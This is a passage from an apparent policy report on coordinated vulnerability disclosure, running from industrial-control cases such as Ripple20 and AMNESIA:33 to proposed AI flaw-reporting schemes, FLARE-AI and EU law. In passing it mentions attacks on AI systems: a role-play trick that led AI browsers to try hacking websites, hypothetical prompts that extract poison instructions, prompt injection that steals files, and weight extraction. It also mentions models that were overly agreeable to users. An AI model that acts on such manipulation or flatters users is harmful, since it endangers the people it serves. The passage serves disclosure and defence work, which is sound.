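CERT/CC's process leaves customers to install the patch, which can take years in factories, power stations and hospitals. The US agency that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities in industrial equipment therefore considers how long customers need when it sets a publication date, and it publishes protective advice for equipment that has no patch. It has also handled several cases in which a vulnerable component was built into hundreds of other firms' products, as model-serving libraries now are in AI products.

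### Why plants and hospitals patch slowly

A controller that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant may run continuously between planned shutdowns, and its operators usually have to stop it to install new software. They test the update first, because a controller that crashes can halt production or injure someone even without an attacker. Many operators also need the equipment maker's approval. A large site has equipment from many makers, each with its own update schedule, and may keep using a machine after its maker has gone out of business.

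Hospitals have a similar problem. According to TechTarget, the security company Cynerio found that almost 80% of connected healthcare devices are used at least monthly, which leaves little time for patching. This is weak evidence, since a device used monthly can sit idle for weeks, but other measurements do show slow patching. Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) found that 97% of the industrial devices affected by URGENT/11, a set of vulnerabilities published in July 2019, were still unpatched in December 2020. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, scanned infusion pumps and flagged 52% of them for two serious vulnerabilities that had been public since 2019. Armis and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that protect such devices, and their figures come from the networks they can see.

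### ICS-CERT's deadline and its exceptions

The US Department of Homeland Security ran a separate response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, which is now part of CISA. ICS-CERT at first let vendors decide when to publish. Peterson (2012), who had criticised this policy, welcomed a new rule in July 2012 in *SCADA Vulnerabilities*. If a vendor did not respond, or would not set a reasonable timeframe for a fix, ICS-CERT could publish 45 days after first contacting it, with or without a patch.

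CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* now applies this rule to industrial systems, medical devices and ordinary software. The 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot delay disclosure by ignoring its email. The rule is more lenient than CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, where 45 days is the default for every report, because CISA sets no fixed deadline for vendors that cooperate.

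In practice, cases often ran much longer. Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a blog, cited an ICS-CERT report showing that in 2015 the team resolved only 27% of its control-system cases within 50 days, while 29% were still open after 200 days. The blog suggested that ICS-CERT was generous in what it considered a reasonable time.

CISA may change the disclosure date because of active attacks, an especially serious threat or a need to change a technical standard. It also considers whether the vulnerability is already public, whether it could affect critical infrastructure, national security or public health, whether effective mitigations exist, and how feasible a patch is. Finally, it considers the vendor's estimate of how long customers need to obtain, test and apply the patch. This last factor already appears in an early ICS-CERT policy, which survives in Japanese translation as IPA's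 *ICS-CERT 脆弱性公開方針*.

CISA does not say whether each factor should make disclosure earlier or later. A danger to public health could justify publishing early, so that hospitals can disconnect their pumps, or late, so that attackers do not learn of the vulnerability before a patch is available. The better choice probably depends on whether the hospitals can do anything useful before then.

Operators sometimes learn of a vulnerability before it is published. Once a fix is prepared, CISA "may work with vendor(s)" to give affected users enough time before publication to obtain, test and apply mitigations. Users have to know about a mitigation to test it, so in effect some of them get private notice. CISA does not have to arrange this, and its policy has no rule for choosing who is told. A water company that is not on the vendor's list would learn of the vulnerability only when it is published.

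The industrial security company Dragos gives vendors 28 days to acknowledge a report and 90 days to act on it, and accepts either a patch or guidance on mitigation (Dragos, 2022). This policy suits equipment whose owners would wait until the next shutdown to install a patch.

### Ripple20: a library with a secret customer list

In September 2019 JSOF, a small security consultancy in Jerusalem, began part-time research on a TCP/IP library sold by Treck, an American company. Devices use the library to send and receive internet traffic. JSOF found 19 vulnerabilities, which it named Ripple20. Four were critical, and the worst allowed an attacker to take control of a device by sending it malformed packets.

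JSOF's *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain* describes how JSOF struggled to find an email contact at Treck and at first got little response because the company was consulting its lawyers. JSOF noticed litigation lawyers looking at its staff's LinkedIn profiles. It then asked a few firms that it knew used Treck's library, including Digi, HP and Intel, for an introduction, and after that Treck cooperated.

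Treck would not share its customer list, partly because of non-disclosure agreements, so it contacted the customers itself. The list would not have covered everyone affected, because the library had also spread inside other firms' products. SC Magazine's *Ripple20 bugs in scores of IoT devices reveal third-party code dangers* reports the researchers' warning that such wide adoption made the flaws extremely difficult to track. Treck sold its library as source code, which buyers could edit, rename and build into larger products. Some buyers were later acquired, and the record of where the code came from could be lost. A Japanese firm, now called Zuken Elmic, had worked with Treck in the 1990s and sold its own branch of the code in Asia under the name Kasago.

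JSOF used several methods to find the rest:

- It worked out what the library's network traffic looks like and gave these signatures to two security companies, CyberMDX and Forescout, which searched their own customers' networks for matching devices.
- It looked for users of the library in public sources.
- CERT/CC and CISA sent mass announcements to their lists of vendors.
- When Zuken Elmic stopped answering JSOF's emails, CERT/CC went through its Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC.

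JSOF contacted more than 500 device makers and other organisations, according to Bitdefender.

The agreed embargo was 90 days. Treck had a patch around the end of March 2020, 45 days before the deadline. Vendors then asked for more time, some of them because of Covid-19, and JSOF postponed publication twice, until 16 June. By these dates, the embargo lasted about 123 days. Treck's patch was ready for the last 78, so nearly two-thirds of the embargo served the firms downstream. JSOF thought some of these firms cared more about their brands than about patching, though this is only its side of the dispute.

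Treck had fixed four of the 19 vulnerabilities years earlier during routine work on its code. One of them, with the maximum severity score of 10, had been fixed in the library since June 2009 but was still present in devices eleven years later. The device makers had not adopted the newer version and probably did not know that it mattered. When Treck told its customers about the vulnerabilities, some renewed their support contracts to get the patches, so Treck seems to have made money from the disclosure.

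The search continued after publication, and by August 2020 JSOF and the security company Tenable had identified 34 more vendors, according to TechTarget's *Ripple20 vulnerabilities still plaguing IoT devices* (2020). In August 2021, Pepperl+Fuchs published *VDE-2021-028* (2021), an advisory on distance sensors that contained Treck's code by way of Digi. Although Digi was one of the first firms JSOF had written to, its customer's advisory did not appear until 14 months after publication.

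### Protection without a patch

On the day of publication, Treck had a patch for its library, but many operators had none for their own devices. CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update H)* (2020) gives "early notice" publicly, unlike the private warning described above. It also recommends baseline mitigations, such as keeping control systems off the internet, putting them behind firewalls and separating them from the office network.

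CERT/CC's *Treck IP stacks contain multiple vulnerabilities* is more specific. It recommends blocking traffic that the attacks rely on, such as fragmented packets where the network does not need them, and supplies rules that detect attempted attacks. A hospital can apply these measures at its firewall without changing the pumps. They give less protection against an attacker who is already on the same part of the network as the pumps.

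Only partial figures exist for how many devices stayed unpatched. Forescout saw more than 90,000 devices running Treck's library on its customers' networks in June 2020. That September, the security company ExtraHop announced that it had found vulnerable software in about a third of the organisations it examined (TMCnet, 2020).

Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria* combines Ripple20 with related research that together found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 network stacks, and it counts about 250,000 vulnerable devices. Of 422 vendors that might have been using these stacks, only 81 had responded publicly. Of those, 36 were affected, 41 were not, and four were still investigating. Ten of the 36 did not plan to release patches and three were still working on them, which left 23, or 5.5% of the 422, that had released patches.

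That percentage may overstate the problem, because many of the vendors that did not respond might not be affected. Among the vendors that admitted being affected, 64% had released patches. But vendors that respond are probably more likely to patch, so the true rate may well lie between the two figures. The silence is harmful either way, because the customers of 341 vendors could not tell whether they had a problem.

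A year later the number of responses had risen to 95, according to Forescout's *What Project Memoria Foretold About TCP/IP Security and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*. In March 2022 CISA added one of the Ripple20 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and gave federal agencies two weeks to patch it. Forescout's staff were still finding devices that ran the old code, including almost 500 vulnerable to Ripple20 in recent work for clients.

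### AMNESIA:33: no owner and no customer list

Treck at least owned its library and could write to its customers. Open-source code can be harder to deal with because anyone may copy it without telling its developers. In *AMNESIA:33*, dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues reported in December 2020 33 vulnerabilities in four open-source network stacks: uIP, FNET, picoTCP and Nut/Net.

The history of uIP, a network stack first released in 2001, explains the difficulty. The stack became part of an operating system called Contiki, which later split into an old version and a maintained one, Contiki-NG. Another operating system, NuttX, copied uIP and developed the code separately, and parts of NuttX went into Samsung's TizenRT. A storage program that ships with several versions of Linux also copied some of uIP. A patch in Contiki-NG does not automatically reach the other copies.

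The Forescout team looked for affected products in datasheets and licence texts, in search engines for internet-connected devices, and in data from its customers' networks. It found 158 vendors, 36 of components and 122 of finished devices. Some may be false alarms, since a licence can mention code that the device never runs. The team considered missed vendors the bigger problem and expected the real number to be higher.

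CERT/CC and ICS-CERT coordinated the disclosure, and GitHub's security team helped them find and contact projects with copies of the code. But only the four projects that still had active maintainers issued official patches. The original uIP, Contiki and picoTCP could still be downloaded but received none. For these three, CISA's *Multiple Embedded TCP/IP Stacks* offers only its general advice about firewalls and network exposure. It lists advisories from just 13 vendors.

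Dos Santos and colleagues describe a backup power supply that a patch for uIP would not have protected. Its maker bought the network card from a second firm, which used an operating system from a third firm that had included uIP in it. The third firm had gone out of business, so nobody was left to put a corrected uIP into the operating system. The power supply would have stayed vulnerable even if a coordinator had contacted every surviving company in the chain.

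### Component lists and statements of effect

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if makers knew what their products contained. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's supplier and version in a form that software can search. A device maker with accurate lists could have searched them for "Treck" on the day it heard of Ripple20. Forescout counted the lack of such lists, along with opaque supply chains, among the biggest obstacles to identifying vulnerable devices. The component information also has to be passed on at each resale, because if Digi's list leaves out Treck, the list of every company that relies on it will too.

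Even an accurate list can cause false alarms. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Critchley and Latonick (2020) examined Ripple20 for Finite State, a device security company, and disputed its severity. Device makers could modify Treck's source code, so a product might contain the library without the vulnerable part.

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) deals with this problem. A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a given vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor that declares its product "not affected" should add a reason, such as that the component is absent, the vulnerable code was left out, or an attacker cannot reach it. NetModule made the simplest kind of statement by hand when it announced that its routers do not use Treck's stack. VEX puts the same information in a form that a customer's software can read and match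 against its component lists. Since half of the 81 public responses that Forescout collected were "not affected", such statements could save operators much work.

In *Transforming Vulnerability Management*, CISA announced CSAF 2.0 versions of its industrial advisories and urged vendors to adopt the format, which is machine-readable and can also carry VEX statements.

These statements are only as reliable as the vendor's investigation. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, ran 54 published exploits against emulated firmware from 566 router and camera models. They found 467 combinations in which an exploit worked on a model, and the public disclosures covered only 45 of them. On 181 of the models with undisclosed vulnerabilities, an exploit still worked on the latest firmware. Most of these are not industrial devices, but the results show that a product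 can be vulnerable even when an advisory does not mention it. VEX at least lets a customer distinguish a vendor that has checked from one that has published nothing.

### Lists for AI components

The two main formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM) can both list AI components. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for models and datasets in 2024. Using these lists to trace a vulnerability is harder when suppliers name the same component differently or leave its identifiers incomplete.

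AI adds its own difficulties. An integrator that downloads a model can record a cryptographic hash, which is a short code, computed from the file, that identifies its exact contents. If the integrator trains the model further, the hash changes, so the list must also name the parent model. An integrator that uses a hosted model can record its name and version but cannot see the provider's serving software. The office company in the earlier example could publish a complete and honest list without knowing that the model company's servers run an altered copy of the vulnerable library.

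VEX works for that library much as it does for Treck's, but it is less suited to a model's behaviour. The office company might declare its writing assistant "not affected" by a prompt injection that steals files through email, because the assistant has no permission to send email. The statement would become false as soon as a product manager added that feature, even if the model had not changed.

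### How far the comparison holds

An integrator that builds on a hosted model is in much the same position as Pepperl+Fuchs with its sensors. It sells a product that depends on another company's work, and it may hear of a vulnerability late or not at all. Its customers may not know that the other company is involved. But a model provider normally has an account for every integrator that pays it directly, so it can write to all of them without showing the list to anyone else, as Treck did. That list will still omit resellers and products built on other products.

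The bigger difference is in how flaws are repaired. A provider can change a hosted model or its servers centrally, sometimes within hours, so a fix for its serving software does not need to wait nearly as long as Treck's patch, which waited 78 days for downstream firms. Changing the model itself is more complicated because it can also break an integrator's product. Integrators, like plant engineers, have good reason to test an update first, but they may not be able to refuse it if the provider withdraws the old version. CISA's practice of giving users time to test is worth copying here, at least when nobody is exploiting the flaw.

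Downloaded weights are much more like uIP. People copy, alter, rename and redistribute them, and the provider has no complete list of users and cannot change their copies. As in a plant with an unpatched controller, the protection available immediately is usually outside the vulnerable component. For example, the surrounding application can restrict what the model is allowed to do.

Some providers offer the same model both as a hosted service and as a download, so a single embargo has to serve two very different groups. If a researcher reports a flaw in such a model, the provider might protect its hosted customers by the next morning and then have little reason to keep the flaw private for their sake. The people running downloaded copies may need weeks to find out what they have and restrict it, and most cannot start until someone publishes the flaw.

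## The case for a reporting scheme built for AI

CERT/CC, CISA and the CVE Program deal with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but many AI flaws involve no attacker. For example, OpenAI changed its models in 2025 after finding that they agreed with users too readily, which sometimes seemed to encourage delusional thinking (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). Supporters of a reporting scheme built for AI want it to cover such flaws, along with biased decisions, false information and instructions for making weapons.

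They also argue that one flaw often affects many models. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researcher Ruth Appel calls such flaws "transferable" because models with similar training data or designs can share them. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a trick that worked on AI web browsers from both OpenAI and Perplexity. It made the browser's model act as if it were playing a game, after which the browser might try to hack a website. LayerX says the browser makers have fixed the problem, so companies can fix a flaw in several products without a special scheme, at least when a security company finds it.

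Finally, many AI flaws cannot be fixed with an ordinary patch. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Every model makes some mistakes, so there is often no clear line between a working model and a broken one. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and once the provider changes it, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem.

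### Judging a model by its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which they model on CVD. They first have to separate flaws from ordinary errors. A report that a spam filter missed one email is not very useful, because every spam filter misses some. Even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the training data needs updating, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are so bad that even a single case is worth reporting.

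The proposed scheme defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended version of the model card, the document in which they describe a model. The intent section gives the model's purpose and, where possible, measurable promises about its performance. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix in the next year. For example, a company that releases a language model with no protections could declare prompt injection out of scope.

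The card for a finished product can include stronger guarantees than the card for the model inside it. A language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the product's card states that a separate filter blocks it. Someone who gets hate speech out of the product has then found a flaw in the product but not in the model.

One of their sample promises is that a malware detector will miss 10% of malicious files, measured separately for each customer with more than 100 connected computers. Suppose such a customer reports that the detector missed 12 out of 40. If the 40 files were a random sample and the true rate were 10%, chance alone would produce 12 or more misses less than once in 2,000 such samples, so the report would be strong evidence of a flaw. The misses would prove little if the customer had chosen files that looked likely to get through. The vendor has far more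 data to settle the question, but it also has an interest in calling the sample biased.

Cattell and colleagues therefore want an independent panel to settle disputes. The finder submits the inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs conflict with the card. The vendor checks the examples and decides whether the behaviour violates the card. If it rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the panel, which can examine the vendor's data privately when it is too sensitive to show the finder. If the panel upholds the report, the vendor starts work on a mitigation. The examples stay on file for automatic retesting, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

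Cattell and colleagues expect finders and vendors to resolve most reports without the panel. The panel would also follow up on its decisions, but their proposal gives it no way to force a vendor to comply.

A more basic weakness is that the vendor writes the card, so it can limit what it is accountable for by promising little. Cattell and colleagues themselves consider the card for Mistral's 2023 base model too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause that would bring a purpose into scope once a set share of users relies on the model for it, whether or not the vendor planned for that use. But individual companies would identify these uses at first, and an independent body might do so later.

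The definition is also awkward when a flaw affects several firms. Suppose a cleverly worded request makes the office company's writing assistant give instructions for making poison. This is a flaw in the assistant if its maker promises safe output, but it may not be a flaw in the underlying model if the model's card contains no such promise. The finder would then have a valid report against the office company but not against the model company, even though only the model company can retrain the model.

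Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at the hacker conference DEF CON. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, in August 2024. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided what to change in the model's documentation. It paid participants who showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

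Changing the documentation is a sensible response to a flaw without a patch because users can at least avoid relying on the model where it fails, though the model itself stays the same. The trial was also an easy one, since it involved a single developer that had agreed to take part and that employed several of the people who wrote it up. It did not test whether rival companies would act on a shared report or accept a ruling against them.

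### Standard reports, legal protection and a coordination centre

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper they wrote with 32 others. They say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when others have the same flaw. Researchers often do not know what to report or to whom, and some have reason to fear legal trouble.

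The paper's first proposal is a standard report. It would list the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, so that a developer could tell a rare failure from a consistent one.

The second is legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of such terms could prohibit most testing. Longpre and Appel want companies to publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke those rules. CISA gives software suppliers similar advice. Stanford HAI explains that the protection should also cover account bans, which can stop research on a hosted model as effectively as a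 lawsuit. Companies should also give researchers a way to report anonymously and still discuss the repair, which an ordinary email address does not allow.

The third and most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Finders would send their reports to the Center, which would forward them to everyone affected, including data suppliers, model developers and the sites that host models. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into products without telling the public, which makes it hard to list every firm that needs a report.

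The Center would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. This could conflict with its handling of private reports, which give vendors time to act, because a public record puts pressure on them. The Center would need a rule for when to publish a privately reported flaw. Waiting until a patch is ready works for most software, but not for flaws that will never have a patch.

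CERT/CC already does much of this work for vulnerabilities, and Lauren McIlvenny of its parent institute co-wrote the paper. The Center would mainly widen the scope to include biased and harmful output. In April 2025 the group was discussing a pilot with possible partners and planning a website for standard reports. It released the website, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), on 1 July 2026.

### Twelve existing ways to report a flaw

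Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems before building FLARE-AI (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). They viewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. The table gives their main findings, with "hazard" meaning a condition that could lead to harm.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Required fields | Total fields |
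|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
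| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC, a public list of AI incidents | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | No | 9 | 10 |
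| OECD framework (not yet a public form) | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offer a route to public disclosure. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a question about whether the flaw is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which reports are urgent.

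Fewer systems meet a combination of needs than meet each need separately. For example, none of the 12 systems lets someone report a biased model anonymously to an organisation that can pass the report on. Anthropic and CERT/CC accept anonymous reports only about vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database has no process for sharing reports.

An organisation may also have a sharing process but seldom use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' written policies are also narrow.

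Many forms also leave out details that a developer needs. A report about "Claude" could concern any of several models, in different versions and modes. The finder could have used the model through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Most forms have a field for the model's name and at best a free-text box for the rest. How the finder reached the model is the most important of these details for multi-party disclosure, because it shows whether an integrator is involved.

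### One report from start to finish

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, 14 were academics, and others came from coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms and child-safety groups. Their list has no category for integrators, the firms that most often learn of a flaw from someone else. Finders generally wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and many of the optional fields appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

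In a hypothetical case, the researcher who got poison instructions from the writing assistant finds that the same wording works on chatbots from two other companies. On FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm? No.
- Could someone with bad intent use it? Yes.
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? No.

If the last answer were yes, FLARE-AI would refuse the report and direct the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this. FLARE-AI uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. This one would presumably be classified as a vulnerability, although the CVE Program might not consider it one.

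The researcher then fills in the six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier apparently does not have to be a name. The researcher can also explain how to reproduce the flaw, state how often it works, and give a session number so the developer can find the conversation in its logs. The form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Academics had asked for these because flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a lot across a population.

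FLARE-AI saves the answers in JSON, a common text format with labelled fields. It also offers JSON-LD, which adds links between entries, for example from a model's name to its developer's website. In the sample file that Longpre and colleagues print, a finder has extracted the last layer of weights from two OpenAI models through ordinary queries, rates the severity as high and plans to disclose the flaw within 30 days. Recipients can use software to sort such files by model or type of harm and convert them to their own format, such as CERT/CC's.

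In the last step, the researcher chooses who receives the report. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the earlier answers, so naming all three products should preselect all three makers. The researcher can change the selection, or download the file without sending it to anyone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

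### Recipients the finder does not know

The automatic selection can only be as good as what the finder enters. If the finder does not know whose model is inside the writing assistant, the report may reach the office company but miss the model company and other integrators that use the same model. Longpre and colleagues leave the final choice to finders so that they keep control of their reports.

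The FLARE-AI paper lists three kinds of flaws as future work: those that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), through dependence on another company's hosted model, and through shared training data. These are some of the main ways flaws pass from one AI company to another. For now, FLARE-AI helps most when the finder already knows which products are affected and wants to avoid filling in many forms.

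If the researcher includes CERT/CC as a recipient, its analysts can do some of the remaining detective work.

Under FLARE-AI's routing rules, however, security vulnerabilities go to CERT/CC, and harm that has already happened goes to incident databases. Bias against older applicants in a hiring model that no employer has used yet fits neither category. A researcher who found this bias could still report it to the model's developer or to a database that accepts hazards, but Cattell and colleagues note that the best-known AI databases have no procedure for coordinated disclosure or for a vendor's reply. A Disclosure Coordination Center would be most useful for flaws like this one, because nobody is currently responsible for coordinating their disclosure.

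### Leaks and unwanted reports

Sending a report to more organisations also makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and that people could misuse a system for distributing reports. They say FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and lets finders decide who receives them. Their design would also send full technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases. They believe the benefits of better coordination outweigh the risks with such safeguards in place.

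The first reply is only partly convincing. Without central storage, attackers have one fewer target, but a report sent to ten organisations is still in ten inboxes. Longpre and colleagues also describe connections through which recipients could search for reports, export them in bulk and send status updates. These connections seem to require someone to store the reports.

FLARE-AI also does little to keep recipients to a common disclosure date. A finder can attach an embargo request, but Longpre and colleagues, unlike Householder in Vultron, describe no procedure for negotiating an embargo. In the poison case, the first company to publish details of its fix could help people use the same wording against the other two. The researcher or an analyst at CERT/CC would probably have to persuade that company to wait.

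The harm a leak can do depends on the flaw. News that a hiring model is biased gives an attacker almost nothing and may help job applicants. A prompt that reliably produces instructions for making poison is dangerous as soon as it becomes public, and may stay dangerous for as long as people can use the affected models. A scheme that accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw therefore needs more than one rule about secrecy. It could reasonably use the opening question about bad intent to decide which rule applies.

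Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence PBC, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but told Knight that schemes like it can attract very large numbers of reports, many of them minor. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, since a search for exact copies would miss most of these.

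Easy distribution makes the problem worse. If finders send the same 1,000 reports to ten organisations and each organisation checks them all, that takes 10,000 checks. If only 100 of the reports deserve attention, and a centre checks all 1,000 first and forwards just those 100 to the ten organisations, the total falls to 2,000 checks, with 1,000 done by the centre and 100 by each organisation. FLARE-AI's direct delivery follows the first pattern. The proposed Center could follow the second, but it would need paid staff, and each report would take longer to arrive. Small developers would probably gain most from the Center, since Longpre and colleagues admit that large organisations are better able to connect their own systems to FLARE-AI.

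### Evidence of use and a bill in Congress

FLARE-AI was released with little evidence of its effect. Security researchers had used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which showed that experts could use the form. Their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination.

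Zhu and colleagues called the July release a demo. It could send reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and otherwise produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. The announcement gives no count of reports and ends with an invitation for readers to file their first test report. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that month, McIlvenny also described what FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC would make possible, and mentioned no completed cases.

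The idea has gained some support in Congress. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a bill from Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would run a voluntary reporting programme and either create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The committee passed the bill in June 2026 as part of a larger package, according to its announcement, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

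The bill defines an AI flaw in almost the same way as FLARE-AI, but adds that a flaw need not involve malice or harm. OpenAI's overly agreeable models could therefore qualify. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross), the sponsors describe the programme more narrowly, as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models.

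Chowdhury's other concern was that a reporting scheme needs a credible organisation behind it. NIST would meet that need, although its vulnerability database has already fallen behind on ordinary software. NIST would also help develop norms for when to make a flaw public. But the bill does not make anyone responsible for contacting affected vendors or managing an embargo, so CERT/CC or a new centre would still have to do that work. Because the programme is voluntary, a developer could still tell no one about a serious flaw it discovers in its own model.

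## The case for legal duties to report

A company that discovers a serious flaw in its own product often loses money by reporting it. Customers may leave or sue, and a rival with the same flaw gets a free warning. Much of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies' customers. Supporters of legal duties therefore want the law to specify who must report a flaw, to whom and by when.

Earlier cases give some support to legal duties to report. Treck consulted its lawyers before it cooperated over the Ripple20 vulnerabilities, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that voluntary investment in security is clearly not enough. She would go further than a reporting duty and have governments consider making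 commercial vendors liable for insecure software.

A duty changes a company's behaviour only if silence costs more than reporting. Suppose a report would cost a company *c*, the fine for silence is *F*, and the authorities discover the silence with probability *p*. A company that considers only money will report if *pF* is greater than *c*. If the fine is €15 million and a report would cost €3 million in lost sales, the authorities would have to catch more than one in five silent companies. They therefore need some way of finding out what companies knew and when.

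### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems.

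The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That CSIRT then passes the notice to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the CSIRT may delay this step on security grounds, under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in December 2025. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the CSIRT may tell them if the manufacturer is slow to do so.

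A customer complaint, a distributor's message or a news report can start the 24-hour reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The Commission considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain after an initial assessment. But the reporting platform opened without a field for when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Authorities that suspect a late report will have to check the company's own records for the date.

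The Act's largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can impose fines only from December 2027, 15 months after the duty to report begins. Even then, they cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Many AI products are outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes software that runs remotely if people only visit it through a browser. The Act does cover installed apps and any remote processing that an app needs and that its manufacturer designed or had designed. A company may therefore have a reporting duty under the Act for its desktop app but not for the chatbot on its website. Freely available open-source software is also generally outside the Act unless someone supplies it commercially, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules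 For Non Commercial Open Source*.

From 11 December 2027, the CRA will also require a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if nobody has exploited it. If the manufacturer has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days for this.

Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer need not report upstream if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes. The last exception could matter a great deal in AI, where companies often keep their own altered copies of open-source software. In the earlier example of the model-serving library, the model company could find and fix the faulty message handling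 in its altered copy and possibly have no duty to tell the volunteers who wrote the library.

### AI laws in Europe and the United States

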